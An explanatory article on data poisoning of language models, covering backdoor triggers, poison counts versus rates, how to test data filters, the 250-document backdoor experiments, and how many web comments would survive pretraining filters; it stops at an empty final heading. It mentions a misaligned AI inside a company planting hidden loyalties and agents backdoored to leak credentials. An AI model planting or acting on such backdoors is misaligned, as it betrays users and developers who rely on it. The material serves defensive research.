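# Poisoned training data in language models, tested with and without safety filters

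## What data poisoning is and how a two-stage test works

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a model's training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour or preference its developer did not intend. The models discussed here are mainly large language models, which learn to continue text from very large collections of it. Companies then turn them into chat assistants or into agents that carry out tasks with software. These models learn their skills and behaviour from the same data, so anyone who can change the data can influence both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists data poisoning both among attacks that make a generative AI system unusable and among attacks that corrupt its output.

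Some of the literature uses "poisoning" more broadly. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found enough confusion to propose separating data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the data and the victim does the training. In model poisoning, the attacker also changes the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Only data poisoning matters for a test of data filters, because filters can't do anything about a tampered training procedure.

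Many attackers want the planted behaviour to stay hidden, so they use a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or a style of writing. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

A two-stage test measures how filtering changes the effect of poisoned data. The experimenter trains one model on the poisoned data unfiltered and another on the same data after filtering, then compares the two.

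### Training stages and who can reach them

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model trains on general text, much of it from the public web. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers and data workers collect, clean and standardise the raw material before pretraining, often filtering out duplicates and harmful content. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. They fine-tune it on example instructions and answers, then train it on judgements about which answers are better. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, where a customer uploads examples and gets back an adapted model.

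More people can poison pretraining data than data for later stages, because anything published on the web may end up in it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives this as its reason for studying pretraining, since attacks on later stages assume access to some part of the training pipeline that an ordinary web author does not have. Contractors may have that access, since developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside firms. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that an adversary could infiltrate these firms, but add that there is less research on how practical this is than on web poisoning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says attackers could also use crowdsourced and open-source instruction collections, because organisations find them hard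 to vet.

Insiders can poison data at any training stage their job gives them access to. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on planted loyalties in future AI systems, lists foreign states, an AI company's employees, and a misaligned AI system working inside the company as possible attackers.

A customer of a fine-tuning service can poison the training data without stealth because the customer supplies it. Here the developer whose intentions count is the company that built the model and trained it to refuse certain requests, and the customer is trying to undo that training. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) covers this case, web contamination, and a case with no attacker, in which a company tries to collect balanced news articles but collects lopsided ones. The model learns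 the slant whether or not anyone intended it, though intent matters for deciding whom to blame and how cleverly the poison may be hidden.

### Poison count and poison rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data, and the poison rate is that count divided by the total number of examples. Five hundred poisoned examples give a poison rate of 0.5% in a set of 100,000 but only 0.005% in a set of ten million.

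If an attack's success depends on the rate of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant more of them as datasets grow, so the largest models get some protection from size alone. If it depends on the count, larger datasets help the attacker, who needs the same handful of documents and has more places to put them. The evidence differs with the type of poison. Souly and colleagues found that the success of their backdoors depended on the count, whereas Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the success of their poison depended on the rate.

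A third pattern fits neither rule. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) held the poison fixed and added clean examples of the same format. When trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never showed the planted habit. When 100,000 clean examples were added, it showed the habit on 72% of prompts that contained the trigger and never on the others. They suggest that the model cannot learn from the poison alone whether the habit belongs to the task or the trigger, because the two always occur together, and that clean examples of the task without the trigger make the distinction learnable. Neither the count nor the rate of poisoned examples is enough to describe a poisoned dataset, so a careful experimenter reports both, along with how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones.

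### Five kinds of poisoned example

Poisoned examples differ in how they carry their lesson:

- Demonstrations of a behaviour pair a prompt with the response that the attacker wants, such as a compliant answer to a request the model should refuse.
- Documents that state a claim assert something in ordinary prose, about a product, a person or the conduct of AI systems, and the model absorbs it as it absorbs other statements.
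- Narrow examples that generalise show one small habit, and the model extends it into a broad disposition that no example displayed.
- Text from a model with a hidden preference, which may consist of nothing but lists of numbers, passes that preference on to a model trained on it, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning.
- Manipulated rewards alter the scores or preference labels of post-training, so that training strengthens responses it should weaken.

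These kinds of poisoning overlap in practice. A set of demonstrations can also generalise, and an attacker can add a trigger to any kind or use none. They differ a lot in how noticeable they are to someone reading the data. A person checking the examples by hand would notice many harmful demonstrations and some false claims, but would see nothing suspicious in numbers written by a model that likes owls. Manipulating a reward doesn't change the text, so there would be nothing in it to notice.

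### Filters, paraphrasing and provider moderation

A data filter is any procedure that removes or rewrites training examples before the model sees them. A quality filter removes badly written, duplicated or useless text, so it may leave well-written poison in place. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that learn from images paired with text, treats an example's quality and its malicious influence as separate quantities, and its results support the distinction. In the five attacks it examined most closely on this point, a standard score for how well a caption fits its picture caught at most 13% of the poison at a threshold that discarded 5% of the clean data.

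A safety filter removes harmful or suspicious content. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a typical one, which uses a blocklist of terms to flag documents. In one version, a trained classifier then reviews the flagged documents and restores some of them. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. This kind of filter can catch poison with objectionable content, but it is poorly suited to catching poison that reads as harmless.

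Some newer filters estimate how much each training example contributes to a given behaviour, based on how it would shift the model's parameters rather than on its content. They then remove the largest contributors. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, both on whole examples and on single tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. The defender has to specify which behaviour to look for, and usually doesn't know this when the attacker is unknown.

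Paraphrasing counts as a data filter even though it removes no examples. Another model rewrites every example, keeping the content but not the exact wording. This should destroy poison that depends on peculiar phrasing, but poison that depends on the text's content or leanings may remain just as effective.

Provider moderation is the set of checks that a company selling fine-tuning runs on the customer's data, on the resulting model, or on both. Unlike the other procedures, it usually leads to a refusal when a check fails. The company rejects the upload or, as Bowen and colleagues saw with some of OpenAI's models, disables the fine-tuned model after training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of defences, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after training, and provider moderation can act both before and after. Experimenters can't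 score the behaviour of a disabled model, so the natural measures are how many harmful attempts get through and how harmful the models that remain available are.

### The arms of a sound test

Comparing only an unfiltered model with a filtered one leaves several possible explanations for any difference. A sound test therefore has at least four arms, each a training run from the same starting model with the same settings.

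The clean control is a model trained in the same way on data without poison. It shows how often the behaviour appears anyway, so that something the model already did, or would have learned from any data in that format, isn't attributed to the poison. The closer the clean data is to the poisoned data, the better the control. Draganov and colleagues made their clean data by having the same model answer the same prompts without the instruction that planted the preference. Others, including Bowen and colleagues, use the model as it was before fine-tuning. This saves a training run but gives a weaker control, because fine-tuning itself can change a score. In one of the settings that Weckbecker and colleagues tested, models trained on the examples with the lowest estimated influence scored below the original model.

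In the unfiltered run, the model trains on the poisoned data unchanged. Without this run, a filter could appear to stop an attack that would have failed anyway. Li and colleagues ran their filter on 19 attacks, one of which succeeded only 0.02% of the time before filtering. They rightly treat that attack as a low-success control, not as evidence that the filter suppresses attacks.

The filtered run uses the same data after filtering. A low score in this run means that any poison left in the data is not enough to plant the behaviour. Counting the removed examples cannot establish this.

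The run with randomly removed examples controls for the fact that filtering shrinks the dataset. The experimenter removes as many examples as the filter did, but chooses them at random. If the behaviour weakens just as much, the loss of data explains the drop, not the filter's selection. In one attack that Li and colleagues examined, the success rate stayed above 87% after random removal but fell to about 4% after their filter removed the same number of examples. Draganov and colleagues use a less closely matched control, removing 10% of examples at random regardless of how many their other filters remove.

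Because the experimenters planted the poison themselves, they can also add an arm that removes all of it and nothing else. This arm shows how well perfect selection would work.

Unequal training time can distort the comparison, because a smaller dataset means fewer training steps unless researchers compensate. *Deep Ignorance* trained its filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the data, so that they saw the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. Clarke and colleagues tested whether added clean data works only by lengthening training. They trained on the poisoned data alone for as many steps as their largest mixture, and the habit still did not appear.

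Two runs that differ only in their random starting conditions can give different scores, so experimenters repeat them. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained each pretraining configuration three times. To test a backdoor, experimenters need prompts with the trigger, prompts without it, and preferably prompts with something similar, to see how precisely the trigger works.

Finally, a test should also run the filter on data with no poison, since that is what a defender will often have. *GradSentry* (2026) includes such a check and reports that filters that cluster examples may single out an abnormal group even when every example is clean. The filter of Li and colleagues removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean single-source collections and 20% in a clean mixed one.

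### How much of the effect a filter removes

The usual score for each arm is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Fendley and colleagues define it as an average over prompts in which each response counts for 1 if it shows the behaviour, 0 if it does not, and something between for partial or uncertain cases. Three of the arms then yield the share of the poison's effect that the filter removed:

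share removed = 1 − (filtered − clean) / (unfiltered − clean)

The denominator is the full effect of the poison, measured relative to the clean control. The numerator is the part of that effect that the filter removes. A result of 1 means the filtered model behaves like the clean control, and 0 means the filter had no effect.

In an invented example, an experimenter plants 500 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000, a poison rate of 0.5%. The filter removes 450 of the poisoned examples and 1,990 of the 99,500 clean ones. Its true-positive rate (the share of poisoned examples it removes) is 90%, and its false-positive rate (the share of clean examples it removes) is 2%.

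| Run (invented figures) | Training examples | Poisoned examples among them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 100,000 | 0 | 10% |
| Unfiltered | 100,000 | 500 | 70% |
| Filtered | 97,560 | 50 | 55% |
| Random removal | 97,560 | about 488 | 69% |

The filter removed 1 − (55 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 1 − 45/60 = 25% of the effect. Using the random-removal score instead of the filtered one gives 1 − 59/60, a little under 2%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the filter's choice of what to remove. A perfect filter would lower the score to 10% and remove the entire effect, but a before-and-after comparison without the clean control would give 1 − 10/70, or about 86%.

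The formula is unreliable when the poison has little effect. If the unfiltered model scored 12% and the clean control 10%, a random change of one percentage point in the filtered run would move the result by 50 percentage points. The result can also be negative, which is not necessarily an error. In one attack in the *TraceGuard* experiments, the success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0% after filtering, even though the filter had removed over 90% of the poison.

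Weckbecker and colleagues use a similar measure. They rank the training data by estimated influence, train separate models on the top and bottom tenths, and divide the difference between those two models by the difference between the fully fine-tuned model and the original one. Their version measures how well a ranking separates influential data from the rest, and it uses the original model as its zero point, whereas the formula above uses a clean control.

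### Why removing most of the poison may change little

In the invented example, the filter removed 90% of the poison but only 25% of its effect. Real filters also remove more of the poison than of its effect, and the gap is often larger.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a model learns a behaviour once it has seen *k* poisoned examples, and that the data contains *N* of them. A filter with true-positive rate *t* leaves (1 − *t*)*N* behind, so it prevents the behaviour only if *t* is greater than 1 − *k*/*N*. With *k* at 60 and *N* at 600, the filter has to catch more than 90%. With *N* at 6,000, it has to catch more than 99%. Real thresholds are less sharp, but where the number of poisoned examples matters, the result still depends on how many remain after filtering. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives similar figures for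 a system that recognises spoken commands. A filter that removed 99% of the poison still left 54 examples, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply.

The poisoned examples that a filter misses may also be unrepresentative of the rest. For the attack whose success rate rose slightly after filtering, Li and colleagues also ran a control that removed only the poison their filter had detected. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with under 2% when they removed all the poison. The undetected examples, less than a tenth of the poison, therefore caused nearly all of these successes.

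Some poison is better counted in tokens than in whole examples. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that in subliminal learning, the signal is carried by a few tokens scattered across many examples, and that averaging over an example loses part of it. They found that masking single tokens generally worked better than dropping whole examples, though results varied by model.

A filter also changes the proportion of poisoned examples in the data that remains. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues with a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the planted habit was most frequent when 30% of the data was poisoned and absent when all of it was. A filter that removed some of the poison from a very heavily poisoned dataset could therefore make the backdoor stronger. This is an inference from the mixtures they trained on and would apply only to poison of that type, but it is another reason to train a model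 on the filtered data and test it for the backdoor.

### When a value has changed

Attack success rate measures a model's outputs. Poisoned data can change those outputs without affecting value formation, the process by which training gives a model stable dispositions about which goals and interests to favour. For example, poison can make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, which is a fault rather than a value. The model would have acquired something closer to a value if it favoured one person's interests in its advice, code and summaries.

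Three signs help tell these apart: the change appears on unrelated prompts, needs no trigger, and survives later training. These are this reference's own criteria, not an agreed standard in the field, and each is a matter of degree.

Unrelated prompts share neither subject nor format with the poisoned examples. If the change in behaviour also appears on these prompts, the model has learnt more than a set of answers. But a broad change is only weak evidence that the model has learnt a goal. A model that has learnt to reply in German, for example, will do so on every subject, even though replying in German is not a goal.

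If a change in a model's behavior needs no trigger, it is part of how the model ordinarily behaves. Forethought makes this distinction for secret loyalties, which are hidden goals of advancing some person's interests. One model pursues the goal all the time, while another does so only after a password appears. By this measure, the second model has changed less, however determinedly it pursues the goal after the password. It may still be more dangerous, because tests are less likely to find it.

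Whether a behavior survives later training distinguishes a settled disposition from a recent impression. Fendley and colleagues call this persistence and measure it as the attack success rate after the poisoned model has been modified, such as by fine-tuning it on clean data. The figure is meaningful only if the amount and type of further training are reported. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data. A quirk can persist as well as a value can, so persistence has to be considered together with breadth and with the model's behavior when no trigger is present.

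## How many poisoned documents it takes: the 250-document experiment

Before October 2025, researchers studying poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang and others that set the share at 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used.

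The team, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, asked whether a fixed number of poisoned documents might be enough instead. Either answer was plausible, because more clean text could dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double that much data, to separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

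The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, one for each combination of eight model and dataset pairings, three poison counts and three random seeds.

The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each one opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because it makes the model useless whenever the trigger appears in its input. In its summary of the work, Anthropic gives the example of someone placing the trigger on websites so that models fail when they retrieve those pages.

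Gibberish is easy to measure and, unlike many behaviours that do more harm, can be measured during pretraining or as soon as it ends. A newly pretrained model has not learnt to refuse anything and will continue a harmful text with more of the same, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers becomes visible only after safety training. Testing for one would have meant completing every pretraining run and then fine-tuning each resulting model.

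To score the models, the researchers had each one continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a text are on average, so random text scores high. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The increase measures how badly the output degrades, not the attack's success rate.

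### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

No model reliably learnt the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250, and their perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model. The attack also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, where they made up 0.00016% of the training data, a share more than 20 times smaller.

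Results during training support the same conclusion. Halfway through, every model has seen about half of its poisoned documents, but the larger ones have read far more clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes began producing gibberish at about the same point, between roughly a quarter and a half of the way through training. With 250, the timing varied more. The smallest model began only after about three quarters of its training and ended with the weakest effect, although its poison rate was the highest. The paper's title term, "near-constant", is therefore more accurate than "constant".

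In Anthropic's charts, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models behaved normally until they had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then the effect grew steeply. This suggests a threshold in that range, so the runs with 100 documents may have ended just before the attack would have worked.

All 72 models trained on some poison, so none was a clean control. The researchers compared each model's output with and without the trigger. An odd phrase alone might disrupt a model's output, but the runs with 100 poisoned documents largely rule this out, since those models stayed coherent after the same trigger.

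The researchers did not filter the training data in any of these runs, and they trained no model on filtered data for comparison. They list data filtering among the defences that future work should explore.

### Switching from English to German

Making a model produce coherent output in response to a trigger might have been harder than making it produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues therefore ran experiments that needed less compute, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies its developers had saved throughout training and published.

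The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate. However, models needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned data matters too, though they did not test this directly.

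The researchers also started from copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and nearly all the way through its training. Each copy learnt the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poison, regardless of how much clean text it had already been trained on. Those four batches held 4,096 examples (1,024 each), far more than 250, partly because such dense batches use poisoned examples inefficiently. Across the experiments, the amount of clean data mattered little, but the results do not establish 250 as a general threshold.

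### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues asked the same question about post-training, where datasets are much smaller. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They did the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For both models, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even as the datasets grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama, and the researchers could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

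The researchers also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. With between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

An appendix fits equations to these results. For Llama, with *n* examples in total and *p* poisoned ones among them, the fitted curve is:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

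As *p* grows, 0.86^p shrinks towards zero and dataset size matters less and less. To keep the success rate the same in a larger dataset, 0.86^p has to shrink by the same factor as the logarithm of *n* grows. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies that logarithm by only 5/3, so by this formula the attack needs between three and four extra poisoned examples. For pretraining, the fitted equation does not contain *n*. The researchers caution that many other equations would fit almost as well, so the weak dependence on dataset size is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

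The fine-tuning experiment shows that adding harmless data doesn't dilute the backdoor, but it doesn't show what would happen if refusals greatly outnumbered the poisoned examples. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. When they enlarged the dataset, they mostly added harmless instructions.

Training settings also change how many poisoned examples an attack needs. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters.

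### How long the backdoor lasts

The researchers also tested whether clean data would eventually remove the language-switching backdoor. They trained Pythia on poisoned data until the backdoor worked almost every time, then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text. The success rate fell slowly. In a separate test on an almost fully trained copy, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took more training than the one before.

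Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. This error soon disappeared during clean training, while the response to the real trigger lasted longer. Testers could therefore be less likely to find a backdoor by accident if the poison appears early in training.

Fine-tuning backdoors were more fragile. When the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed, Llama's success rate dropped almost to zero.

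Training that directly countered the planted behaviour worked even faster. The researchers simulated safety training by fine-tuning models to answer German questions in English. With at least 100 such examples, the attack's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same kind of training brought it close to zero in Pythia. Ordinary safety training would similarly counter a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but it would not necessarily affect a behaviour that the developer never thought to correct.

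Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this question inconclusive.

### What a filter would have to do

In this experiment, the number of poisoned documents determined whether the attack succeeded, so we can use its thresholds in the earlier calculation of how much poison a filter must catch. If an attacker plants 10,000 poisoned documents, the filter needs a true-positive rate above 97.5% to leave fewer than 250 of them, and at least 99% to leave no more than 100.

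| Poisoned documents planted | True-positive rate that leaves fewer than 250 | True-positive rate that leaves no more than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | above 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | above 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | above 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | above 99.75% | 99.9% |

These figures are calculations, not experimental results. They depend on the threshold applying to other models and other planted behaviours, and on the documents a filter misses being as effective as the ones it catches. The right-hand column is the safer guide because nobody tested counts between 100 and 250, and the larger models' curves began to climb near the bottom of that range.

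An attacker can cancel out an improvement in the filter by planting more poisoned documents. If a developer cuts the share that the filter misses from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker can plant ten times as many and leave the same number in the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* similarly concludes that filters need near-perfect recall (the true-positive rate) when a small amount of poison is enough for an attack to succeed.

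False positives make it hard to check flagged text by hand. At the average length in this experiment, 10,000 poisoned documents would make up about 0.0065% of the 260-billion-token dataset. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean text would flag 260 million clean tokens, about 15 times the amount of poison. A developer could probably do without that text, but reading it to find the poison would be a huge task.

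Quality filters might easily remove the gibberish, because they are designed to catch useless text such as long runs of random tokens. The calculation matters more for poison that reads like normal prose, and it applies only to documents that reach the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) likewise treats a small number of documents as a realistic threat only if they survive the developer's data curation.

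Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited more by getting their pages into a training set than by how many they could write. According to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short notice about the study, the purpose of publishing was to raise awareness so that others protect their models. Moving second helps defenders only if they can recognise the poison. A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the planted behaviour has no simple way to confirm that a filter caught 99% of the poison.

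### Harder behaviours and larger models

Producing gibberish is a malfunction that serves no harmful goal beyond disruption. The pretraining experiments changed some of the models' outputs, but nothing in the results suggests that they changed the models' values. The behaviour depended on a specific phrase, and a poisoned copy of Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the original on benchmarks. The fine-tuned models that answered harmful requests came closer to a change in values, but they still refused those requests without the trigger.

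The largest model is also small by 2026 standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but says it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

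Later experiments suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether 250 documents could make an agent run a malicious command, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The success rate was 0% at all three sizes. Each configuration was run only once. The models also went through clean post-training before the test, so the backdoor may never have formed, or it may have formed and then disappeared. If harder behaviours do need more poisoned documents, a filter can miss more of those documents and still prevent the behaviour.

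In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a higher threshold in fine-tuning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to leak the user's credentials once a certain year arrived, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs. They counted a backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with 750 or fewer poisoned examples reached that level, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Chance played a large part near the threshold, where the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four otherwise identical runs.

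These results support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, although the amount of clean data varied only about fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. The amount of clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

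Clean data can help create a backdoor as well as hide it. Fine-tuning a model on obsolete bird names can lead it to answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues paired these names with a trigger. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of responses to the trigger showed the 19th-century persona. After they added 20,000 clean examples with modern bird names, the figure for Google's Gemma-3-4b-it rose to 77.3%. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same total number of examples, it was 7.7%. The backdoor needed both enough poisoned examples and clean examples to contrast with them. In pretraining, the rest of the dataset may already provide that contrast, which would help explain why adding more clean text did little to protect the models in the 250-document experiment.

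For some kinds of poisoning, the poison rate matters, not just the count. Draganov and colleagues found that the rate determined whether their hidden preferences took hold, and it also affects general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting clean text, with no backdoor involved. This decline approximately followed a power law, *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poison rate and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. This is compatible with the 250-document result. Training on clean text directly improves a model's ability to predict clean text, so it counteracts poison that degrades that skill. But clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove a backdoor.

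## Poison placed in web comments: what ordinary data filters remove

In the 250-document experiment, the poison was already in the training data. An attacker on the open web must first get it past filters that discard most of what a web crawler collects. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would succeed through comments on ordinary websites, where strangers can add text to pages they do not own.

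Earlier research concentrated on a few well-known sources. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia by making edits just before someone copies the site. They calculated that this could poison up to 0.27% of one pretraining dataset, but they did not check whether the edits would pass the filters used to prepare such a dataset.

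### From comment to training data

Graf and colleagues simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and followed the comments through a real data-preparation pipeline. They posted nothing on other people's live websites. To check that posting works, they posted comments on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments in their sample. Those comments appeared intact in the extracted text.

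The pipeline produced Dolma 3, the pretraining data for an open family of models. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how the pipeline processes web pages. It first extracts the text from each page's code. Simple rules then remove spam, adult content, non-English text, and pages that are too short, too long or too repetitive. Finally, the pipeline deletes duplicates, and a classifier scores the remaining pages for quality.

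The researchers call their estimate HalfLife. It multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

- About 3.4% of crawled pages carry comments that an outsider could add to.
- Text extraction preserves 71.9% of the simulated comments.
- The filters keep 5.5% of the extracted comments. Three steps let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reaches them.

The product is about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, a difference too small to affect the argument. If an attacker commented on every page that allowed it, about 13 of every 10,000 crawled pages would reach the dataset with the comment intact. This figure is not the dataset's poison rate, because the filters also remove other text and a comment is only part of a page.

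### Filters that look for quality

The pipeline removes nearly all documents, so removing 94.5% of the extracted comments does not by itself show that it is a strong defence. For Olmo 3, the rules cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut those to 9.7 billion. Less than 4% remained, even before the developers selected any for quality. Heavy losses are normal at this stage. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a reconstruction of the filters behind the web dataset RefinedWeb kept 13% of the data.

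The pipeline therefore removes about 95% of poisoned pages and about 96% of clean ones, so it filters poison about as well as removing the same share of pages at random. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples, and the Olmo team removed duplicates across 104 crawls that often contained the same pages. If poisoned and clean pages are removed at similar rates, filtering reduces the number of poisoned pages but leaves their share of the data about the same.

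These filters aren't designed to catch poison. They evaluate each page as a whole, and a comment is usually a small part of the page. The developers trained the quality classifier to prefer text that resembles helpful answers to questions and instructions over ordinary web text, but it doesn't check whether statements are true. In one example from Graf and colleagues, a simulated comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia easily passed the quality filter.

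The researchers also tested whether an attacker could get more comments past the filters by rewording them. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had passed. The survival rate did not increase significantly, plausibly because the outcome depends largely on the host page.

Quality filters do catch some kinds of poison. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes poison meant to let dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data. An optimisation procedure chose the poison's token sequences for their effect on the model, regardless of whether they read as normal text. An ordinary quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. A fluent comment about cars or aircraft would be much less likely to get that rating.

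### How many comments an attacker would need

A single comment on a suitable page has about a 4% chance (71.9% × 5.5%), or one in 25, of reaching the dataset. An attacker would therefore need to post about 6,300 comments, a small number for automated spam, to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in the previous experiment.

This comparison is flawed because the 250 documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, far more than a typical comment, and contained gibberish, which quality filters would probably remove. An attacker whose poison reads like ordinary comments might need more than 250 of them.

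The attack may be practical if its effect depends on the number of planted claims, but it becomes much harder if the effect depends on their share of the training data. The lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested in training was 0.001% of tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture holds 5.9 trillion tokens, so that rate equals 59 million tokens, or about a million comments of 60 tokens each. If 4% of comments survive filtering, an attacker would have to post about 25 million.

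The estimate may also be too high. The researchers identified comment sections from the saved page code, so they could not tell whether a site's server blocks automated posting. They used Common Crawl as a stand-in for the crawlers of large AI companies, which may visit different pages at different intervals. Moderators might also delete a comment before any crawler arrives.

Another pipeline could give a quite different result. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three text extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. Trafilatura, one of the three extractors, also has an option to exclude the comment sections at the bottom of articles. A developer who used it successfully would stop this attack before any filter ran, but would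 also lose genuine discussions.

Graf and colleagues suggest the less drastic step of filtering comments separately from the main text. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without an account, and comparing successive crawls of a page to find new comments. Website owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast anyone can post. Developers of models in languages with little online text have more reason to take these precautions, because an attacker needs less material to reach a high poison rate in those languages.

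### Why advertisements failed

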